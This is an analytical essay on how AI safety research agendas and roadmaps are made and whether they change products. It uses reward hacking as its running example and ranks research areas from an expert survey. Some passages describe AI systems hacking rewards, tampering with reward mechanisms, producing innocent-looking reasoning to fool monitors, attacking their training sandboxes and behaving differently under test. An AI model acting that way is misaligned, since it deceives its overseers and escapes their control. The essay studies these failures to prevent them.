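# Research roadmaps for AI safety: how they are made and whether they change what gets built

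## What a research roadmap is and what it is for

A research roadmap is a plan that lists the questions a field should work on, sets an order, targets or dates for the work, and identifies who should act. Companies have drawn up such plans since the 1970s, first for consumer electronics and later for computer chips, aerospace and energy. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, researchers began publishing lists of priorities around 2014, and AI companies and government bodies have since taken part. These documents are meant to make AI systems safer by improving choices about research. It is hard to tell whether they succeed, because years can pass between a published plan and a changed product, and many other things influence engineers in the meantime.

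### Agendas, roadmaps and technology roadmaps

People use the word "roadmap" loosely, so it needs defining. Garcia and Bray (1997), in *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping*, a report from the US national security laboratory Sandia, complained that many people treat it as a synonym for any plan. Phaal (2015), in *Roadmapping for strategy and innovation*, cites a survey that found more than 2,000 roadmaps in the public domain, and he partly blames the diplomatic "Roadmap for peace in the Middle East" for spreading the word to documents unrelated to the original method.

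A research agenda is a published list of research questions with reasons for working on them. It need not specify who will do the work, in what order or by when. One example is *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make very capable AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The overview sets no deadlines. It presents six topics, including how to build a system that cooperates when its programmers correct it, and promises to explain why MIRI chose them.

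A research roadmap is a research agenda that also states the order of the work, targets or dates, and who is expected to act. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. One of its goals is for Anthropic to develop, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method for attacking its own safeguards that beats the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme.

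A technology roadmap, as Garcia and Bray define it, starts from a set of product needs and identifies the critical requirements, the performance targets, and the alternative technologies and milestones for meeting those targets. The first roadmap Motorola published, which Phaal reproduces, was for car radios and linked the company's technology investments to its product plans ten years ahead. Garcia and Bray insist that planners start with a need, such as a car that uses less fuel, and then consider lightweight composite materials as one possible way to meet it. Under their definition, starting with the composites and looking for a use is not roadmapping.

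A document's label is therefore a poor guide to what it contains. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) calls itself a "new roadmap" for machine learning (ML), but it offers problem areas and research directions that people could take up over the next few years. That makes it an agenda by the definitions above. This is not a criticism, since an agenda may be all that a young field can use.

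### Four steps from a question to a product

A roadmap changes a product only through the work of other people. Four things have to happen:

1. Someone chooses the questions.
2. Researchers do the research.
3. The research produces a method that works in a real system at a cost its builders can bear.
4. The people who build or run the system adopt the method, meaning that they use it routinely. Publication does not count, and neither does a single demonstration.

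If any step fails, the product stays as it was. The third step can fail even when the research is good. For example, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, considered the well-chosen question of how to stop a robot from doing incidental damage while it carries out a task. The obvious first answer, penalising the robot for every difference between the present and initial states of the room, was unusable because the robot would also resist changes that other people make, and even changes that would happen naturally.

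Failure at the fourth step is common in corporate laboratories. Phaal describes a global packaging company whose business units paid a levy for long-term research at a central laboratory. The laboratory produced interesting technology, but the units did not deploy it, and people began to worry that the company would close the laboratory. The company held a series of roadmapping workshops that brought laboratory and business staff together, and the general manager of each business unit owned the resulting roadmap. The company then strengthened the research programmes that matched the units' priorities and moved money to fill the gaps. By Phaal's account, the units then pursued new opportunities. This is only one company, though, and Phaal co-authored the workshop method it used.

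Something similar seems true of parts of AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international agenda with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers, describes the science of preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material as comparatively mature. According to the agenda, the obstacles to protection are a lack of common standards, slow adoption, and safeguards that users can remove. It also states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, a roadmap that only generates more research will do little in those areas, whereas getting builders to use existing methods could do a lot.

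A count of papers on a listed question is evidence about the first two steps but not the last two. Even for the first two, the roadmap's credit is uncertain, because the research might have happened anyway. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's post announcing *Concrete Problems*, Olah (2016) acknowledged that machine learning researchers had already thought quite a bit about most of the paper's five problems. Crediting the paper with later work on those problems requires some idea of what the researchers would have done without it.

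### Purposes, and who has to act

Many early AI safety agendas were attempts to recruit researchers. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) hoped that the open problems in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the full version of MIRI's agenda, would guide people eager to do early work on the subject. Olah, who had a different audience in mind, described most earlier discussion of AI risk as "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to tie it to practical machine learning, so Amodei and colleagues picked problems that were ready for experiments at once. These agendas depend on individual researchers deciding that a problem is worth some years of their time, and having a problem they can start on matters much more to those researchers than dates or assigned owners.

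A roadmap can direct money only if funders act on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is an open letter with a longer document of research priorities attached. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks to humanity as a whole, issued it after a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015. On 15 January, Elon Musk announced $10 million in grants for the research the letter called for, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported at the time. Musk linked the gift to the letter, but he had also attended the conference, so it is unclear how much the written priorities added to what he had heard there.

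A roadmap can also coordinate competing firms if they find something they are willing to share. Garcia and Bray argue for this because a technology may be too expensive or too slow for one company to develop alone, and companies working separately will pay for the same research twice while missing other things. Chipmakers managed it by cooperating on manufacturing technology while competing on chip designs. The 2026 Singapore agenda looks for similar "areas of mutual interest" in AI, such as risk thresholds and ways to verify that a developer is keeping its commitments, and cites Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information, as a precedent. The analogy is reasonable, but someone at each AI company still has to judge that sharing a particular result will do the company little harm.

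Anthropic's roadmap is mainly meant to put pressure on Anthropic itself. Many of its goals need people from departments with separate reporting lines, and the company hopes that making the goals public will be a "forcing function" that gets these people to act. But it reserves the right to change the goals, and says only that it will strive not to weaken them merely because it cannot meet them. Anthropic also hopes that other developers will publish roadmaps of their own, and there is some precedent for this. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks similar to the one Anthropic first published in 2023. GovAI would like them to copy the roadmap as well, but worries that some will use Anthropic's latest revision of its framework as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

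Finally, a roadmap can inform regulators. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that regulators can set higher, more actionable and less intrusive standards when researchers have ready-made safety solutions. This purpose depends heavily on the third step, because a regulator can hardly require a method that does not yet work. Legislators and standards bodies must then write the requirement. To make their job easier, the 2026 Singapore agenda groups its research priorities under policy headings such as cyber misuse, child safety and mental health.

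### The Sandia procedure

Garcia and Bray wrote their report because they thought companies and industries had always focused on the roadmap as a document and neglected the process of making one. They divide that process into three phases.

The first phase is preliminary activity, which has three steps. The planners check three essential conditions: people see a need for a roadmap, several groups with different perspectives take part, and the effort starts from needs. Then they secure leadership and sponsorship, which must come from the group that will carry out the plan and benefit from it. Industry therefore leads an industry roadmap, and customers, suppliers, government and universities take part. Last, the planners define the scope and boundaries, including the time horizon. Industry roadmaps typically look at least 10 to 15 years ahead, with intermediate points every three to five years.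 Garcia and Bray warn that an industry can easily spend six months on this phase, partly because many American companies did not know how to collaborate.

The second phase, development, produces the roadmap itself. Its seven steps are easiest to follow with Garcia and Bray's own example of an energy-efficient car:

1. Identify the product on which the roadmap will focus. If future needs are very uncertain, the participants work through scenarios, such as a large oil find or a new oil shock, and look for needs common to all of them.
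2. Identify the critical system requirements and their targets. For the car, one requirement is fuel economy, with targets of 60 miles per gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005.
3. Specify the major technology areas that could help, here materials, engine controls, sensors, and modelling and simulation.
4. Specify the "technology drivers", the variables that will decide between technologies, and set targets for them. To reach 80 miles per gallon the engine controls may have to adjust the engine every so many milliseconds, which in turn fixes how fast the controlling processor must run.
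5. Identify the alternative technologies and estimate when each will mature, with points at which to pick a winner or drop a loser.
6. Recommend which alternatives to pursue, given their cost, speed and performance.
7. Write the report, which should include the factors that would sink the plan and the areas it leaves out.

Steps 2 to 4 matter most because they tie each research target to something the product must do, so that anyone can ask how many miles per gallon a faster processor would add. Garcia and Bray warn that doubling a technology's performance may hardly affect the product's value if some other factor has become the constraint. Tying research targets to product requirements is much harder for AI safety. The 2026 Singapore agenda reports consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and the real tasks on which they are reliable, and with such gaps a better test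 score may not mean a better product.

The third phase, follow-up, also has three steps. A much larger group critiques and validates the draft, often at a workshop. The participants then develop an implementation plan, which may consist of separate project plans at each company. Finally, they review and update the roadmap routinely, preferably as fast as the technology changes. Garcia and Bray expect this phase to go badly if the decision-makers did not commit at the start, because the roadmap may then miss the issues the decision-makers need to resolve, and they may not use it.

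Later experience supports this, though the evidence is limited. Phaal notes the common claim that making a roadmap matters more than having one, because the process gets people talking and builds consensus. He adds that a healthy process should also challenge the consensus, as Motorola did by requiring a minority report. He also summarises a 2003 study for the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, in which De Laat and McKibbin reviewed 78 roadmapping initiatives that extended beyond a single company. Their lessons include linking the roadmap clearly to decision-makers, having industry own it from the start, and monitoring its uptake and impact. Phaal lists these as good practices but gives no figures for how much difference any of them made.

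Sandia's rule about sponsors fits AI safety poorly, because researchers wrote most of the field's agendas. Some of them worked at AI companies, but they were proposing questions, not committing their employers to use the answers. Anthropic's roadmap comes closest to meeting the rule, though only for one company.

### AI safety agendas, 2014–2026

- **December 2014:** MIRI published its technical agenda of six topics, which it later retitled "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from a second agenda on machine learning.
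- **January 2015:** The Future of Life Institute released its open letter, which Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced on 11 January, together with a document of research priorities that Dewey (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, presented as examples and not a complete list.
- **June 2016:** Amodei and colleagues, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out five practical problems about accidents in machine learning systems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
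- **September 2021:** Hendrycks and colleagues named four problem areas in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.
- **April 2025:** More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss the draft of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which groups research into risk assessment, development and control.
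- **February 2026:** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect with a section on the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a section that remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July.
- **July 2026:** After a second Singapore meeting in May, with participants from 13 countries, the updated consensus added a fourth area, societal resilience, on the ground that growing misuse and malfunction had shown prevention alone to be insufficient.

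## Dividing a safety problem into research questions

"Make AI safe" is too broad to research directly, so someone first has to break it into questions small enough to answer. The agendas published since 2014 do this in at least five ways. The choice affects who does the work, since a question that calls for a proof attracts different people from one that calls for a monitoring tool. The differences are easiest to see by following one problem, reward hacking, through all five. In reward hacking, an AI system scores well on the measure used to train or test it without doing what people meant the measure to capture. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess, and so closes its eyes.

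### By source of failure

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues classify accidents by where in the design process something went wrong. Many of their examples involve reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and comes to favour the actions that earn more. The designer has a task in mind, writes down an objective that should stand for it, and trains the system on that objective. This can fail in three places:

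- The designer writes down the wrong objective, so that even perfect learning from unlimited data would lead to harm. The objective may leave something out, in which case the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean. This is a negative side effect. Or the objective may have an easy solution that satisfies its wording and defeats its purpose, which is reward hacking.
- The designer can tell good behaviour from bad but cannot afford to check often. The robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers and put aside stray phones. Asking the office staff whether they have lost anything would settle doubtful cases, but the robot cannot ask every time. Supervising a system under such limits is called scalable oversight.
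- The objective is right, but the system does damage while it learns, or learns from poor data. A robot that experiments with mopping should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

If reward hacking comes from a wrong objective, the obvious remedy is for designers to be more careful. Amodei and colleagues think this misses the point, because several general causes make a good objective hard to write:

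1. The system cannot observe its goal directly. The robot sees only part of the office, so the designer rewards it according to the messes it sees. In theory there is always a reward based on actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective, but it is often too complicated to use.
2. Complicated systems have more bugs, and some bugs raise the reward.
3. Abstract goals may need a learned measure, such as a neural network that judges whether a room is tidy, and some inputs fool neural networks.
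4. A measure may track the goal only until a system optimises it hard, an effect known in economics as Goodhart's law. Cleaning normally goes up with the use of bleach, but a robot that earns reward for using bleach may pour it down the drain.
5. Part of the objective may reinforce itself. If a website shows popular adverts in larger type, they attract more clicks and become more popular still.
6. Some physical device has to compute the reward, and a capable enough system could tamper with it.

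Researchers can study each cause with its own experiments. The designer could discourage tampering by giving negative reward as soon as the system plans to replace its reward function. If unusual inputs can fool a measure, the designer could train the measure on such inputs. Amodei and colleagues also propose a second agent that searches for situations to which the first assigns a high reward but a person would assign a low one. Another of their proposals is to add "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that stop the system if it exploits them. They do not claim that any of these is a full solution. Capping the reward, for example, would not stop a robot from closing its eyes, and a capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it. But a machine learning researcher with a simulator could start on most of these ideas right away.

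The three places overlap. If someone could spend several hours inspecting the office after every cleaning, they would find the hidden mess, so reward hacking is partly a problem of oversight taking too much time. Treating it as an oversight problem changes the research question. Amodei and colleagues describe a version of reinforcement learning in which the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but researchers judge it on all of them. The system then has to learn which easily available signals predict the real reward, and when to stop trusting them. A first test would be an Atari game in which the system receives very few direct rewards and relies mostly on the score on the screen. Two researchers who read the same paper and set out to prevent reward hacking could therefore spend the next year on quite different experiments.

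### By missing theory

Soares and Fallenstein wrote MIRI's agenda about systems smarter than humans. Nobody knew much about how to build such systems, so they could not start from a fault in a design and instead looked for theory that builders would need whatever the design. According to an anonymous explainer, *What technical problems is MIRI working on?*, the institute started by asking which parts of the problem we would still be unable to solve if the problem were much easier. If people wanted nothing from a machine except as many diamonds as possible, for example, human values would pose no difficulty, but the builders would still need to know how to make the machine reliably learn about its surroundings and choose between plans.

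In the agenda's introduction, excerpted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, Soares and Fallenstein ask how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals its builders give it, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct the mistakes in its first version. Four of the agenda's six topics address the first question: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to reason about logical facts one has not yet worked out) and "Vingean reflection", which MIRI explains as reliable reasoning for agents that improve themselves.

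Reward hacking does not appear in any of the agenda's headings. It seems to fit under value specification and, less obviously, under realistic world-models. If the diamond machine has a counter, it can raise the count by making diamonds or by tampering with the counter. The research question is then what it would mean for the machine to have a goal about diamonds rather than about the number on the counter, when it can alter both. This is close to the sixth cause on the 2016 list, but mathematicians and logicians are best placed to answer it in this form, and their answer would be a definition or a theorem.

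The main reason to want such an answer is that it might hold for any design, including designs that do not exist yet. But researchers have no system to test it on, so it is hard to know whether they have formalised the right thing. The list also reflects MIRI's view of where it could be useful. In the agenda's first version, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein headed one part of the discussion "Topics that are Tractable, Uncrowded, and Focused". By those criteria, a very important topic could be missing from the list because many people were already working on it.

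### By layer of defence

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the field more by what could stop a failure than by where it begins. Their four areas work like layers. Robustness research helps systems withstand hazards, monitoring research helps people identify them, alignment research is about steering the systems, and systemic safety research aims to reduce the hazards of deployment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes this scope as wider than that of the 2016 paper because it includes monitoring and systemic effects. Hendrycks and colleagues narrow the field in one respect, by concentrating on problems they expect to get worse as AI systems become more capable. Reward hacking should qualify, because Amodei and colleagues expected it to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

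Reward hacking spans several layers. An alignment researcher would ask how to give a system an objective that it cannot exploit even when it optimises hard. A robustness researcher, who already studies inputs that fool image classifiers, would try to protect a learned reward against similar inputs. A monitoring researcher would look for signs that a hack is under way, which may be possible without understanding its cause. A systemic safety researcher would ask how to arrange a deployment so that a hack does little damage.

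This division allows for remedies that the 2016 one would be unlikely to suggest. In June 2026 The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reported on an experiment in which OpenAI added a small share of conversations about traits such as truthfulness and fairness to its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which included tests for reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on reward hacking. OpenAI had not repaired a faulty reward function, so a researcher working through the six causes would probably not have tried this, but someone who thinks of alignment as steering naturally would. However, OpenAI chose the tests itself, and the gap between benchmarks and real tasks applies to them too.

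Splitting the problem between layers also has a drawback. Each group can reasonably hope that another group's layer will catch what its own misses, and nobody is responsible for checking whether one failure could get through all four layers.

### By stage of a system's life

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) divides research by when people would use the results. Risk assessment informs decisions about building and releasing a system, development covers building it, and control covers monitoring the finished system and intervening when necessary. Development follows a standard sequence from safety engineering, in which people specify the behaviour they want, design a system to match, and check that it behaves that way.

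Along with that sequence, the *Singapore Consensus* makes a distinction that is useful for studying reward hacking. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it meets the needs of users, developers or society. If the specification said only that the robot should see no messes, a robot that closes its eyes would pass verification but fail validation. A robot that exploits a programming error to award itself points fails verification as well, because its reward function does not compute what the designer specified. Software engineers can look for verification failures with tests and formal proofs, but to find validation failures they need someone who knows what the office staff want.

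At the other stages, evaluators and outside auditors would try to measure how often a system hacks its reward and how much harm results, and the people who run the system would want to know how to detect a hack and intervene in time. Developers usually have different teams for testing, building and operating a system, so it is fairly easy to find the right people for each question. The boundaries between stages still depend on what counts as the system. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. By its definitions, the filter belongs to control if the system is only the language model, and to development if the system includes the filter.

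In 2025, societal resilience was the last subsection under control. The 2026 update made it a separate area, on the ground that prevention was not enough. The update also moved monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem from control to the new area, which includes incident response and infrastructure for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The reason for this change is clearest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters for anyone to download. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. Much of the remaining protection depends on people who had no part in building the model, such as programmers who patch vulnerable software and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

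For reward hacking, the fourth area leads to questions about other people's systems. If an agent takes a harmful shortcut on someone else's server, how does the server's owner find out whose agent it was, report the incident and repair the damage? Cloud providers and incident-response teams are better placed to answer that than the researchers who trained the agent.

### Backwards from a safety case

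All the divisions so far start from the problem. Another approach is to start from a decision someone has to make and ask what they would need to know. One example is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. In its own sketches of safety cases, Anthropic quotes a definition from the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), a government body that tests advanced AI. The definition requires a compelling, comprehensible and valid argument that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment".

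*Safety Cases* (2024) proposes that developers specify the outcomes they consider unacceptable, then break the claim that these outcomes are unlikely into smaller claims. They use goal structuring notation to draw a flow chart of the claims and the strategies for justifying them. They can also assign a probability to each claim and combine these into an overall estimate of risk. Finally, they consider whether parts of the system that look safe separately could cause an unacceptable outcome together. Any claim in the chart that lacks good evidence becomes a research question.

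On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case. Most of the guidelines, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them, bear on reward hacking directly or indirectly. A case that a training run will not cause serious harm through reward hacking could use them to support four claims:

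- Training does not teach the model to hack. People and AI agents review the training data, and the automated graders that score the model penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Researchers would still have to estimate how many hacks the review misses.
- If the model hacks anyway, the monitors notice. This depends partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's advice is to hide this reasoning from the graders, since a model that earns reward for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to produce it while still cheating. An open question is how informative the reasoning remains as training continues.
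- If the monitors miss a hack, the model stays contained. Partly trained versions of frontier models attack the sandbox, the isolated environment in which training takes place, so that engineers can close the gaps. It is unclear how much a failed attack by today's model proves about a more capable one.
- The model behaves no better in tests than elsewhere. Developers track how often it recognises that it is in a test, and set levels at which they stop. Someone has to work out what those levels should be.

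Developers will have to answer most of these questions themselves, because they have the training runs and the records. Outsiders can check an answer if the developer publishes enough. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally exposed the chain of thought to some graders while training several released models, which put the second claim in doubt. It checked whether this had made the monitors less useful, found no clear sign that it had, and published the analysis. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, mostly agreed.

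A safety case is a useful source of research questions because someone is waiting for the answers. If the evidence for a claim is poor, a developer that takes its own procedure seriously has a reason to delay the run. By its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and again before public release. In September it had still called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

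A safety case can also fail because its writers take a claim for granted or never think of a kind of failure. The claim about containment is an example of the first. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and OpenAI now says the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. An example of the second came the same month. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a few employees a model that could work on a task for a long time, and saw kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured. It paused access and turned the failures into new tests, which it could hardly have derived from a chart drawn in advance.

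### Checking the categories against accidents

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, asked how well the 2016 categories describe failures that have happened. For three of the five problems (reward hacking was not one of them), they found real cases that fit the definitions and examined what the definitions left out.

Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal car crashes as their cases for safe exploration. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, and a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Tesla's system had not distinguished the white side of the truck from the sky, and Uber's had not identified a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk. The 2016 vocabulary describes an important part of both cases, which is that the companies were improving their systems on public roads at the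 risk of other people's lives. It is much less useful for describing the causes that, according to Raji and Dobbe, the National Transportation Safety Board emphasised in its investigations.

At Uber, the operator had been looking at her phone. Managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did, and the board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could have overridden Autopilot at any moment, but he relied on it too much and was not ready to act, and the way the car checked his attention did not keep him engaged. Both companies had a safety mechanism of the sort a technical agenda might recommend, and both mechanisms failed because of how people used them.

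Raji and Dobbe illustrate negative side effects with *Doe v. Netflix*, a class action over the exposure of customers' viewing records in a competition to improve the company's recommendations. "Side effect" describes the harm to customers reasonably well but describes its cause poorly, because the exposure resulted from a decision by the company and not from anything the recommendation system did. Raji and Dobbe suspect that Netflix would have been less willing to compromise if US law had protected video records less strongly. They also point to harms that occur before a system does anything, such as low pay for the workers who label disturbing training data.

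Scalable oversight fits its case best. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years in an adviser for cancer treatment based on IBM's Watson. Privacy law made patient records unavailable, so the system learned from medical guidelines and journal articles, which were more accessible substitutes for the information that mattered. Raji and Dobbe describe how doctors revised the guidelines for lung cancer after regulators approved a new drug in 2018. The approval rested on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, and four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe say the programme closed as a result, but the article they cite for the closure dates from 2017, so the 2018 approval cannot have been the reason. The mistake doesn't affect their more general point, which is that some tasks suit machine learning badly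 and the right decision may be to use it elsewhere. IBM's genomics project, which had structured and consistent data, was the most successful Watson product at the time.

From these cases, Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety researchers should study how engineers build and maintain systems as well as how they formalise objectives, should derive their problems from real incidents, and should involve the people a system affects. Four cases picked to match definitions cannot show how common each kind of failure is, and Raji and Dobbe present their workshop paper as an initial investigation. Still, the Uber crash is a serious problem for any plan to prevent accidents by working through the 2016 list, because an engineer could have solved all five problems and the managers would still not have been checking on the operators. A safety case has a better chance of exposing that lack of oversight,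 but only if someone thinks to include the claim that managers watch the operators and asks for proof.

The same gap could arise with reward hacking. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for alerts that notify a person on call and automatically pause the model's run. The pause is a sensible precaution against the Uber problem because it works even if nobody reads the alert, but someone still has to decide when the run may continue.

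### The reply from machine learning

Amodei and colleagues can be defended on the grounds that they never set out to cover all of this. They wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy, fairness, economics and policy, but limited their paper to accidents that come from the design and training of a machine learning system. Judged by that scope, the Netflix case is hardly an objection, because it concerns privacy. The narrow scope also helped them find problems that were ready for experiments.

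*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) soon turned four of the five problems, including reward hacking, into small simulated environments as part of a wider set. The experimenters trained two standard learning algorithms in them. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but failed the tests of whether they were doing what the designer intended. The experimenters had expected this, since neither algorithm had a mechanism for it. The result is modest, but other researchers can repeat the experiment and try to do better. There is no comparable test for "inadequate safety culture". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the "Scoping Argument", which holds that criticism of whole social systems tends to produce recommendations, such as calls for justice or inclusivity, that engineers find hard to build into a model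 or its training.

Roytburg and Miller also provide some evidence that the separation limits collaboration. They examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that about 83% of collaborations were between authors on the same side. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two sides. They sorted papers and authors by keywords, so some of the gap may be a difference in vocabulary, and the data don't show that the 2016 paper caused it. But it would not be surprising if researchers who define safety as a property of the objective and the training data rarely write papers with people who study institutions.

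The defence explains why the 2016 list leaves organisations out, but it is a weaker reason for the whole field to do the same, because questions about organisations and users are workable too. As Raji and Dobbe point out, researchers had already studied over-reliance on autopilots thoroughly. The knowledge about what went wrong in the Tesla belonged to specialists in how people work with machines, who were not the audience for *Concrete Problems*. A comparable study of reward hacking would examine how often staff at an AI company act on an alert, and whether they can stop an expensive training run without first persuading a manager. The 2026 Singapore update comes close to proposing this when it calls for clear processes for escalating concerns inside organisations, although its guide for policymakers lists this item under mental health and consumer protection.

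## Ranking the questions

Each of these divisions produces more questions than anyone can work on at once, so someone has to decide which come first. One way is to poll specialists, and another is to bring them to a conference and revise a text until they can all accept it. Nuclear engineers draw up a scoring table for one accident at a time. These procedures can put the same questions in opposite orders, often because of how people score the questions rather than because they disagree about them.

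### Polling specialists

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, polled researchers for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They hoped to tell funders which technical research would reduce risk most for each extra dollar. The poll had four steps:

1. **Making the list.** They started mainly from a 2024 review of open problems with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. After consulting about 15 experts they had 105 research areas in 20 categories. They left out governance and anything else that did not act on the model or its immediate surroundings.
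2. **Recruiting.** They invited 515 researchers, most of them authors of papers that they had picked as examples of each area. Only 53 took part, between December 2024 and March 2025.
3. **Rating.** Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated the areas in them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements. For importance, the statement was that resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, it was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances.
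4. **Combining.** O'Brien and colleagues averaged each score and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either statement and ranked the other 76.

The output is a single list. These are its top five and bottom three, with two areas from the middle:

| Place | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
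|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
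| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 |
| 74 | Double descent and overparameterisation | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscapes | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Respondents clearly preferred testing and monitoring to theory. The bottom three areas are all about the mathematics of why neural networks learn as well as they do. Decision theory, one of MIRI's six topics in 2014, ranked 53rd.

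The exact ranks mean much less. The survey produced 546 ratings, about ten per respondent but only about five per area. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it 5. If one had given it 3, the area would have ranked sixth. The published list of the 15 most promising areas also contains an error. It is supposed to include only areas that averaged at least 4 on both scores, but two of them averaged 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability.

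Raters also disagreed much more about some areas than others. The sixteen people who rated research on detecting hidden abilities in models, including the ability to underperform on a test on purpose, mostly agreed. The variance of their ratings, averaged over the two scores, was 0.29, so a typical rating was about half a point from the mean. Twelve people rated building AI systems whose safety people can formally verify, and the variance of their ratings was 2.80, which is very high for a 1-to-5 scale. That area ranked 45th, with average scores of 3.92 and 3.33. Hardly any of the raters may hold a view close to those averages, and a funder would learn more from hearing people at the two extremes argue.

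The ranking's most serious gap is the omission of five entire categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and safety in systems other than language models. These categories contain 24 of the 29 areas that O'Brien and colleagues dropped. They dropped these areas because too few respondents rated them, not because respondents judged them unpromising. They had spread their invitations fairly evenly across the categories, but most respondents came from machine learning and computer science. Anyone who reads only the ranking will not notice the gap, which resembles the separation between safety and ethics that Roytburg and Miller found in conference papers.

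O'Brien and colleagues are open about most of these limits. They call the results "directional", say that they received fewer responses than they had aimed for, and acknowledge that they cannot check whether people favoured their own fields, because the survey was anonymous. I expect some favouritism in any survey that asks researchers to rate the areas they write about. One of the headline findings is that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both scores, which O'Brien and colleagues consider "a strong signal" for funders. Favouritism weakens this finding, because researchers are unlikely to choose a field they think is unimportant or hopeless.

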